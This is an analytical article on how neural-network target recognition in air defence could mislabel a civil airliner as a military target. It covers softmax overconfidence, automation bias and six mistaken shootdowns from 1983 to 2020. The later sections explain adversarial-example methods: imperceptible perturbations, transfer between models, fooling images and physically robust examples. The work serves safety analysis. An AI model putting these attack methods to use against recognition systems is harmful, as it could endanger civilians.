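# How target recognition AI could be deceived into treating a civil airliner as a military target

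## What a recognition system sees and how it can be wrong

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "airliner" or "fighter". Armed forces run it on images from cameras, heat sensors and radar. Older versions relied on features that engineers chose by hand, while newer ones use neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to tell the classes apart. An adversary can prepare an input that a neural network misreads with high confidence but a person would recognise without hesitation. This well-documented weakness raises the possibility that someone could deliberately make an air defence system label a civil airliner as a military aircraft, and that a crew or an autonomous weapon would then fire on it.

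The recognition software is one part of a longer process, and how much harm a wrong label can do depends heavily on the rest of that process.

### From radar contact to launch

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student engineering report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides a generic air defence engagement into four functions. The unit first senses, by detecting an object, tracking it and collecting data to identify it. It then communicates, which includes sharing the information, estimating what the threat could hit and choosing a course of action. It engages by choosing a launcher and sending the command to fire. Finally, it checks whether the interceptor hit, and starts again from the first function if the interceptor missed.

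The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff define identification as working out whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. They define "combat identification" more strictly, as characterising the object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. (These definitions come from an edition of their doctrine that a new one replaced in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists one change to the definition of combat identification, from "attaining" to "achieving".) A logic tree sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and the unit follows it under that category for as long as the track lasts.

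An ATR model classifies an aircraft by type, but the unit wants to know whose aircraft it is and what it is doing. Several air forces fly tankers and patrol aircraft built on airliner airframes, so the unit may not learn either from even a correct classification.

### The evidence a unit weighs

Most of the evidence comes from radar and radio signals rather than images. Successive radar returns form a track that gives the aircraft's position, course, speed and height. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal to the aircraft and checks for a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can have many causes, from hostile intent to a broken radio. Receivers may also pick up signals the aircraft emits, such as those from its own radar.

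Flight plans and airways supply context. Military planners must account for international air corridors, and the Joint Chiefs note that these stay open to civilian aircraft, even those an adversary operates, until the proper authority closes the route and notifies pilots. Lange writes in *New AI-Enabled Cameras Improve Airspace Monitoring in Washington Area*, an official account of the system around Washington, D.C., that air defence crews there treat an aircraft as a problem when it strays from its assigned flight plan and is out of radio contact.

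The remaining evidence is how the aircraft appears to a sensor. "Non-cooperative" recognition techniques need no reply from the aircraft. For instance, they can identify its type from the detail of its radar echo. Cameras provide visible and infrared images, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed image from echoes collected along the sensor's path. ATR based on neural networks mostly uses this physical evidence.

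The Joint Chiefs rank evidence of an aircraft's identity by how directly it bears on the aircraft. Positive identification relies on physical or electronic evidence, including IFF replies, visual recognition and non-cooperative techniques. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's behaviour. A unit assumes that an aircraft is friendly while it follows the airspace rules, and may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and has not been positively identified. An airliner that is off its route and silent is therefore in some danger even when no machine learning is involved.

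### What an ATR model computes

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes ATR as having two components. A detector proposes regions of the image that may hold a target, for example because something there is moving. A classifier then assigns each region to a class.

Engineers train the classifier on images that already carry labels. For each image the network computes a raw score for every class on its list, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

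$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, and the sum runs over all classes. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability $p$ of the correct class. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1.

The probabilities always add up to one, so when an object belongs to no class on the list, the network still divides the whole total among the classes it has. Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, call this a risk of "nonsense prediction". *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) explains that softmax measures only how likely one known class is compared with the other known classes.

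Suppose a model has three classes, "transport", "bomber" and "fighter", and gives an image raw scores of 1, 4 and 0.5. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities and gives "bomber" about 93 per cent. An object that resembles none of the three might get raw scores of −3, 0 and −3.5. Softmax again gives "bomber" about 93 per cent, because subtracting the same amount from every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The high figure means that the object is much more like a bomber than like the alternatives, but it is easily misread as meaning that the object is very like a bomber.

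Engineers can set a threshold so that the system outputs "unknown" whenever the top score falls below it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat but does not deal with fooling images, which a model confidently labels as something people do not see in them.

Safaei and colleagues tested how well recognition methods identify known vehicles and label unfamiliar ones "unknown". They used a public set of visible and thermal images showing eight kinds of ground vehicle, including a pickup and a sport vehicle as well as tanks and other fighting vehicles. They trained on five kinds chosen at random and tested on all eight, so the correct answer for the other three was "unknown". With images from all distances pooled, a method based on the highest softmax probability was right 81.1 per cent of the time on visible images and 78.1 per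 cent on thermal ones. A method based on raw scores was less accurate, at 74.8 and 72.1 per cent, so keeping the information that softmax discards does not solve the problem by itself. Their own method, which adds a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class that can reject the main classifier's choice, reached 86.3 and 86.4 per cent. Roughly one answer in seven was still wrong, and an older method was slightly more accurate on visible images at 3,000 metres.

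The percentages for ground vehicles do not carry over to aircraft, but the mechanism does, because softmax works the same way whatever the object is. A model trained only on the fighting vehicles in that set could only label a pickup as one of them. The problem is worse when an unknown object looks like a known class, because models then give it unjustifiably high confidence, as *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes. An airliner fits that description fairly well for a model trained on large military transports but not on airliners.

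Setting the threshold also requires a judgment about which errors are more acceptable, which mathematics cannot settle. Lowering it reduces missed targets (false negatives) but causes more harmless objects to be classed as targets (false positives). Commanders already face this choice without ATR. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction, in which a commander may accept less certain identification and a greater risk of hitting friendly forces to prevent any attacker from getting through.

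### Three causes of misidentification

A recognition system can misidentify an aircraft because of an unintentional error, false or missing identity information, or an input designed to exploit the model.

A recognition system can misidentify a target even when no one is trying to deceive it. Cruz and colleagues describe a scenario in which a destroyer's system has encountered many drone swarms, all of them harmless. When a smaller swarm approaches, the system does not class it as a threat, and the drones attack. They also consider the opposite mishap, in which the ship fires on harmless drones, and trace both to the training data. Similar errors can occur without a learned model. Units sometimes apply the identity of one track to other aircraft that seem to be flying with it, a practice the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association".

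A unit may lack information about an aircraft's identity, or have false information, even when its sensors and classifier work perfectly. It may receive no reply from the aircraft, never get the flight plan, or be given an untrue report. This problem, too, is much older than neural networks, and it played a part in several of the historical shootdowns.

Only the engineered input is peculiar to machine learning. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Decoys and camouflage also deceive people, and a trained person can judge roughly how convincing a decoy is. Alhajjar writes that adversarial attacks succeed under conditions that are "quite unintuitive for humans", which makes the attacks hard to anticipate. The attacker may not need access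 to the model, because an input that confuses one model often confuses another.

Cruz and colleagues list "misidentify friendly for threat" as a single safety concern and attribute it to faulty programming, trouble between operator and machine, or adversarial attack. These causes can look identical to the operator, so a wrong label on a screen is weak evidence of deception. Showing that an adversary caused it requires first ruling out the more ordinary explanations.

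### Two ways for people and models to disagree

Alhajjar gives examples of two ways that engineered inputs can make a model's output differ from what a person sees. In one, a classifier labels a school bus an ostrich after small changes to the pixels, though any person still sees a bus. In the other, a model detects an object in random-looking noise, where a person sees no object.

In air defence, the equivalent of the school bus example is an image that people plainly see as an airliner but the model classifies as something else. This is the mismatch that could put passengers at risk. A person could catch it if they had a usable picture and time to look at it. Neither is certain in air defence, where a target may be far beyond visual range and a radar image may mean little to an untrained person.

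In air defence, a fooling image would be a pattern that looks meaningless to people but that the model classifies as a fighter. Since no airliner needs to be present, the more likely results are false alarms and wasted missiles. Fooling images are relevant here mainly because they show that a high score is weak evidence that an object looks like a fighter.

The danger to an airliner also depends on which wrong label the model gives it. The label "bird", for example, would not endanger it. Researchers call an attack untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if only one chosen wrong label does. Making an airliner pass for a military target is close to a targeted attack, because only a few military labels would work. Success rates for untargeted attacks therefore overstate this danger.

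### How far a wrong label travels

Suppose an airliner is flying along an airway and a camera system labels it a bomber with high confidence. The first check on this error is sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor into one judgement. Here the other evidence contradicts the camera, because the track looks like an airliner's, the route is a civil one, and the aircraft answers by radio. Whether that corrects the error depends on how the system combines evidence. A rule that weighs everything together would probably override the camera's label, while a rule that raises an alarm on any single hostile indication would pass the error along. Fusion helps least when the other evidence is already poor. If the airliner has left its route or is not answering, the false label seems to confirm a suspicion the operators already had.

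In the Washington system, crews turn to the cameras when they cannot tell from radar data what an object is. The software proposes an identity, and a human operator can then override or refine it. FlightGlobal also describes the system as not fully automated. An early response to a suspicious aircraft is to use an eye-safe laser to signal the pilot to turn away and call the controllers, so a wrong label could be corrected before anyone considers a weapon. Major Nicholas Ksiazek, who worked on the upgrade, told Lange that better cameras free operators to think about an aircraft's intent, which is a fair argument for this kind of automation.

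American doctrine also separates the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit (for example, to send a fighter to intercept) and the authority to engage. Holding one does not imply holding the next. A "hostile" label may change what a unit is allowed to do, but somebody must still decide to act.

Some weapons compress these steps. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the closely corresponding settings of two American air defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot.

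| Setting | Who assigns the identity | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification (both systems) | Operator | Operator |
| Identification doctrine (Aegis); automatic identification (Patriot) | Software | Operator |
| Auto SM (Aegis); semiautomatic engagement (Patriot) | Software, which also picks out threatening targets | Operator |
| Auto-Special (Aegis); automatic engagement (Patriot) | Software | Software, unless an operator halts it |

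The Joint Chiefs write that letting software assign identities saves work and time in a crowded sky, but can lead to mistaken identification and the "engagement of noncombatants or civilians".

The middle rows of the table offer less protection than they seem to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSET found it among Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war, when operators in some cases confirmed engagements against tracks that the system had misidentified. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as concluding that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Cruz and colleagues count mistrust of a machine's recommendation as a separate hazard, and a crew that has learned to ignore its software might ignore a correct label of "airliner".

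In the bottom row, an operator must notice the error and intervene before the missile arrives. Such settings are well established. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, Patriot, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-class loitering munitions as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. But the inputs that CSET lists for automatic identification on Aegis and Patriot are location, speed, course, IFF replies and electronic emissions, and do not include camera or radar images. On that public description, a deceived image classifier could set off an automatic launch only if someone had first connected its output to the firing rules.

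## Aircraft shot down by mistake, 1983 to 2020

Air defence crews have fired on airliners when no image classifier was involved. In the six cases below, which are not a complete list for the period, crews destroyed four airliners and two allied warplanes, killing 1,036 people. No investigation of these cases has found that anyone designed an input to deceive the system that fired.

| Date | Aircraft | Who fired | What they took it for | Deaths |
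|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1983 | Korean Air Lines 007, Boeing 747 | Soviet interceptor | American reconnaissance aircraft | 269 |
| 3 July 1988 | Iran Air 655, Airbus A300 | American cruiser | Iranian F-14 fighter | 290 |
| 23 March 2003 | British Tornado | American Patriot battery | Missile that homes on radars | 2 |
| 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | American Patriot battery | Ballistic missile | 1 |
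| 17 July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines 17, Boeing 777 | Buk missile crew in separatist-held Ukraine | Probably a Ukrainian military aircraft | 298 |
| 8 January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines 752, Boeing 737 | Iranian missile unit | Incoming hostile target | 176 |

### Korean Air Lines 007

Korean Air Lines 007 left Anchorage for Seoul, drifted north of its route and crossed Soviet territory over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, reopened its inquiry after Russia released the flight recorders. In 1993 it concluded that the pilots had held a constant magnetic heading without noticing that the autopilot was not following the navigation system.

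An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders assumed the intruder was also an RC-135. ICAO found that they had not tried every available means of identifying it. Nobody called the airliner on the international emergency frequency. The interceptor fired warning bursts from its cannon, but the shells were not tracers, so the airliner's pilots probably did not see them.

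Gennadi Osipovich, the interceptor's pilot, told the New York Times in 1996 that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civil type. He said that this meant nothing to him, because a civil aircraft is easy to convert to military use, and that his controllers never asked what type it was. He gave this account 13 years after the event, so it should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, the only person with a clear view of the aircraft correctly identified it as a civil type before shooting it down.

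### Iran Air 655

Iran Air 655 is the best documented of these cases because the ship that fired recorded data from its own computers. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

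The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark. Ships had a standing instruction to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

From take-off until the missiles hit, the airliner's transponder sent a single code in Mode III, a format that civil and military aircraft both use. But soon after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification reported a brief reply in Mode II, a military format, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis recorded no Mode II reply from the airliner. The sailor's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen area, which he had to move by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation's reconstruction,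 he left that area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply.

Several other checks might have corrected him. He looked at the list of scheduled airline departures, but Iran Air 655 had left 27 minutes late. Another officer said the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it. The ship also sent repeated radio challenges, some on a military frequency that airliners do not use and others on the civil emergency frequency. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with two control centres to monitor the emergency frequency. ICAO's inquiry found that only one challenge specifically identified the airliner, as the Los Angeles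 Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. It also found that the Vincennes could not hear the pilots talk to air traffic control.

### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing continuously, from 900 feet at first detection to 13,500 feet when the first missile struck, but three operators gave U.S. Department of Defense investigators quite different figures.

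| Point in the engagement | Aegis record | An operator's account |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles from the ship | 8,400 feet, climbing | 12,000 feet, then starting to descend |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Around missile launch | About 12,000 feet and 380 knots, climbing | 7,800 feet and 445 knots, descending |

Some of these memories probably formed after the missiles hit. One operator remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and a range of six miles, but the tapes show the airliner passing that height 33 seconds after the first impact, as it fell toward the sea. He seems to have remembered the falling wreck as an attacking fighter. The ship's report to headquarters later that day contained the same error, describing the aircraft as descending at 7,800 feet.

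Some of the mistaken reports came before the launch, so false memories cannot explain them. A petty officer was calling out the aircraft's range and height over an internal voice circuit, and his figures were correct until it was about 15 miles away. He then began to report that it was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height, and his air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking them. General George Crist, who reviewed the U.S. Department of Defense investigation as head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console directly in front of the adviser would have exposed the error.

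Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for an explanation, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who has settled on a story about what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The petty officer had no doubt that he was watching an F-14 that was ignoring warnings. An attacker would be expected to dive and accelerate, and he reported that the aircraft was doing both.

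The idea fits the late errors, nearly all of which put the aircraft lower and faster than it was, but it remains an opinion. The medical team reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and the exact words of the height reports are lost because the circuit that carried them is not on the investigators' list of recorded circuits. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer may have read out only the range or confused it with height. Range shrinks as an aircraft approaches, so listeners who took the numbers for height would have thought the aircraft was descending. Expectation would still help explain why nobody questioned the descent.

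The reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Crowe added that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Rogers had known of the contact for about three minutes and 40 seconds, during which one of his guns jammed and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. He had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals.

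The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing them. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, the frigate's captain judged the contact harmless because of its path, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. This suggests that the Vincennes crew could have reached a different conclusion from the available evidence, although the captain of the Sides was judging an aircraft that was not heading for his ship.

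The crew's version was the first to be made public. President Reagan spoke of a "proper defensive action" in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), and the Navy at first maintained that the airliner had been descending. The Pentagon contradicted this in its own findings, published that August. It faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

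### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Vincennes crew disregarded data that their computers had recorded correctly. In Iraq in 2003, two Patriot crews trusted their computers' incorrect identifications, which makes their shootdowns the closest precedent for a machine misidentifying an airliner.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes how Patriot classed a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews fired on both aircraft, and three airmen died. Patriot's software did not use images, so these cases are evidence about automated classification in general, not about neural networks that read images. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, that the crew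 got no IFF reply, and that they had about a minute to decide.

American Patriot units engaged 11 tracks during the main fighting. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. That sounds like a very inaccurate system, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The two figures are compatible, because the share of engagements that are mistakes depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky as well as on the error rate:

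$$\text{share mistaken} = \frac{F e}{F e + H}$$

Here $F$ is the number of friendly flights, $e$ is the chance that the system engages any one of them, and $H$ is the number of hostile targets engaged. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make $e$ about one in 20,000. The true error rate per encounter was higher, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery. With $H$ equal to nine, the share is 2/11, or 18 per cent. An error rate that looks excellent in testing can therefore produce a large share of wrong engagements when real attackers are rare, as they are around a busy civil airport.

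Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that the developers had not fully fixed the problem and that operator training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its users had developed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised routines more than judgment, and the Army often placed inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley therefore warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army taught them.

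MIT Technology Review describes a screen that shows the computers' conclusions as icons, so an operator sees the label more readily than the evidence behind it. Operators had also lost some of the skill needed to question a label. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills for tracking the wider air picture had "atrophied".

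The Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews often did not receive the outside information that should have let them catch the errors. The military IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the links between Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were too weak to give a shared picture, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a mass missile attack but not conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended giving operators more control over engagements. That would help only if they also had time and independent evidence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either.

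Pilots could make the same kind of mistake. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army reported no casualties.

### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from farmland under separatist control. The court thought the crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft, which is plausible because separatist forces had shot down several in the preceding weeks. Investigators have not publicly identified the crew, and no record of their radar screen has emerged, so it is not publicly known what convinced them to fire or whether they tried to check the target.

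More is known about Ukraine International Airlines 752, although most of the information comes from Iran. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. Flights continued to leave Tehran. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reports that two missiles destroyed the Boeing just over two hours after the military had told civil controllers that airline departures would need clearance.

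According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the missile unit had moved during the night and had not realigned its radar, so the system showed directions about 107 degrees wrong. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore looked like a target approaching the capital. The operator tried to report it, but his message did not reach the coordination centre, and he fired without the permission his orders required.

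Outsiders have not been able to verify this account. Iran left the military's role out of its accident investigation, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada objected. It is also unclear whether anyone passed the civil flight information on to missile units in the field. A misaligned radar is a much weaker excuse if the unit had that information.

### What the cases have in common

In the well-documented cases, the crews were on high alert, which explains why they acted on weak evidence. A crew that already expects an attack is easily convinced that one has begun, and the same cue on an ordinary day might have prompted another look. Most of the crews also had very little time. Korean Air Lines 007 is a partial exception, since Soviet forces had about two hours between its arrival over Kamchatka and the shootdown. However, they lost track of it for part of that time, and when it reached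 Sakhalin they had only minutes before it would leave Soviet airspace again.

Communication failed in different ways. Soviet controllers did not call the airliner on the emergency frequency. The crew of the Vincennes called repeatedly but probably reached nobody. The Patriot batteries and the Iranian unit had poor communications with their own side. Crews then treated silence as a sign of hostility.

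The people who decided to fire had little information and relied heavily on a single cue. The Soviet commanders knew that a spy plane had been present earlier in the night, and the crew of the Vincennes had one stray transponder reply. The Patriot crews had the software's label, and the Iranian operator had a direction of flight. Each cue was wrong or misleading for an ordinary reason. An adversary who wanted to cause such a shootdown would need to corrupt only the cue that the crew trusted most.

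### Would automation have prevented them?

Supporters of automation can point out that software is not subject to panic or expectation bias. Cruz and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to reduce information overload, which the crew of the Vincennes suffered.

Iran Air 655 is the best case for this view. Aegis had the correct height and transponder code throughout, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system alone. A modest aid, such as Crowe's suggestion that the large screens show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending", would have been enough to correct the crew's mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending. Automating the decision itself would have been riskier. Crowe noted that Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types, so software would have needed rules for doing so, and the rule then in force was to label everything from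 Iran an assumed enemy. Software applying that rule would have started by treating the airliner as an assumed enemy, as the crew did.

The Patriot shootdowns are direct evidence against the claim, because the automation made the error. Better software might have classified both aircraft correctly, but nobody could have relied on it without tests in conditions like the crowded sky over Iraq. The 1988 and 2003 shootdowns also undermine any simple rule about whom to trust, since believing the computer might have saved the passengers in 1988 but would have killed the airmen in 2003.

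If Osipovich's account is accurate, automatic recognition of the aircraft type would probably have changed little for Korean Air Lines 007. Soviet forces did not know why the aircraft was there, and they could not have learned this from its appearance. A warning in the airliner's cockpit that the autopilot was not following the planned route would have been far more useful. For Malaysia Airlines 17, we cannot test whether automatic recognition would have helped, because nobody knows what the missile crew saw. A live feed of civil flights could have shown an airliner at that position, but it would have helped only if the crew had the feed and looked at it.

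If Iran's account of the 2020 shootdown is correct, a classifier that relied on the radar's directions would have had the same 107-degree error. An automatic check of the radar's alignment might have found the error, as might a comparison with the civil flight plan if the unit's communications had been working. The surest safeguard would have been a lock that prevented a launch until permission arrived, which requires no recognition software. However, such a lock has a serious military drawback, because an enemy could disarm the battery by cutting its communications.

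## How small changes to an image mislead a classifier, 2013 to 2019

The six shootdowns had ordinary causes. The evidence that someone can design an input to mislead a machine comes from laboratories, where computer scientists worked mostly with photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, and with scans of handwritten digits. Their results show what an adversary can do to a neural network under favourable conditions, and which of those conditions matter most.

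### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. They chose a picture and a wrong label, then had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the typical change to an AlexNet picture was about 0.0065 per pixel. The altered pictures printed in the paper look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich".

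Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The noise was about 16 times stronger than their engineered changes and left the digits barely readable to a person, yet 51 per cent were still classified correctly. None were classified correctly with the engineered changes. A classifier that copes well with grainy or blurred images may therefore still fail completely against an adversary.

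The search was a white-box attack because it required full knowledge of the network. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model's internals. Secrecy offers limited protection, because Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one model often mislead another, a property called transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested one network on digits altered to mislead the other. At the original strength, it misread only 5.9 per cent of them, compared with 2.4 per cent of digits with random noise of similar size. When they strengthened the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of that strength. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness could not be due to the peculiarities of one training set.

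### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that small changes to an image can mislead a deep network because much of what the network does is close to linear. It multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. When a sum has thousands of terms, tiny changes that all push it in the same direction can change the total a lot. Researchers had first suspected that deep networks were too complicated and behaved erratically between the examples they had learned.

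Take a score that is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02. An adversary may change each input by no more than 0.01. Raising an input that has a positive weight adds 0.0002 to the score, and so does lowering an input that has a negative weight. If the adversary picks the right direction for every input, the score moves by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 2.$$

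Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down. Each change still moves the score by 0.0002, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so about 100 more changes move the score one way than the other. The score moves by about 100 × 0.0002, or 0.02.

The same calculation works for any number of inputs $n$, weight size $w$ and change $\epsilon$:

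$$\text{worst case} = n w \epsilon, \qquad \text{typical random case} = \sqrt{n}\, w \epsilon, \qquad \text{ratio} = \sqrt{n}.$$

The square root appears because the variances of independent pushes add, so the variance of the total is $n$ times that of a single push. The typical size of the total is the square root of its variance, so it grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The worst case is 100 times the random one with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 times with a million. Smaller weights would reduce both effects but leave the ratio unchanged.

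A shift of 2 in the score can easily change the answer. Suppose a model has two classes, and the score is the amount by which "cat" leads "dog". If a photograph of a cat scores 1, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 73 per cent. The worst-case change to the image lowers the score to −1, and the probability of "cat" falls to 27 per cent. A typical random change of the same size moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

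Mathematical work on linear classifiers supports this. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes one with 2,500 inputs that tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise, which is consistent with a ratio of 50, the square root of 2,500. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to an adversary who can change an image only within a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the possible directions. This adversary needs a change about ten times as large as an unrestricted one does, but people might still not see it in a detailed picture.

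A real network is more than one long sum, so Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well the linear approximation worked. They treated each network as linear around a given picture and changed the picture once, in the direction the approximation predicted would be worst. On GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, a change equal to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file was enough to change a photograph's label. On MNIST, they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, which are visible but leave the digits readable. One network then misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. A rule that reports "unknown" whenever confidence is low would have caught few of those mistakes.

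### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images from scratch instead of starting with real photographs. Their program, modelled on evolution, altered images at random, ran them through a network and kept those that scored highest for some class. They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures but mostly got static and abstract patterns, which the networks still labelled with great confidence.

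On the digit network, the median confidence in these images reached 99.99 per cent. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, with a median confidence of 21.6 per cent, although confidence reached at least 99 per cent on an image for 45 of its 1,000 classes. When the program produced regular shapes and repeated motifs, the median rose to 88.1 per cent, about the same as for real photographs. Many of the patterns contained a fragment of the class they matched, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

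Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers divide the space of possible images. The network learns borders between classes, and every possible image falls on one side or another. The region it assigns to "baseball" is much larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets a high score even if it is far from any real photograph. An article from The Verge, reproduced on downes.ca, gives the example of a lion with features so exaggerated that no person would recognise it, but which is "an extremely liony lion" to the classifier.

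Goodfellow and colleagues showed that fooling a network often required no elaborate search. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a digit network, and for 98 per cent of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. Nguyen and colleagues found that retraining helped in some cases. When they added fooling images to the ImageNet training set as a separate class, the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But their digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as it had been at the start.

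### From image files to printed objects

All these experiments altered the image file itself. An adversary outside the laboratory can usually change only the object being photographed. Early adversarial examples often stopped working when the viewpoint or lighting changed, which led some researchers to doubt that they mattered in practice.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues dealt with this by searching for a change that works on average across many simulated views of an object, rather than in one fixed picture. They tested it on 3D models of ten ordinary things, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, each with 20 randomly chosen wrong labels. In simulation, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4 per cent of views on average, though results varied widely between objects.

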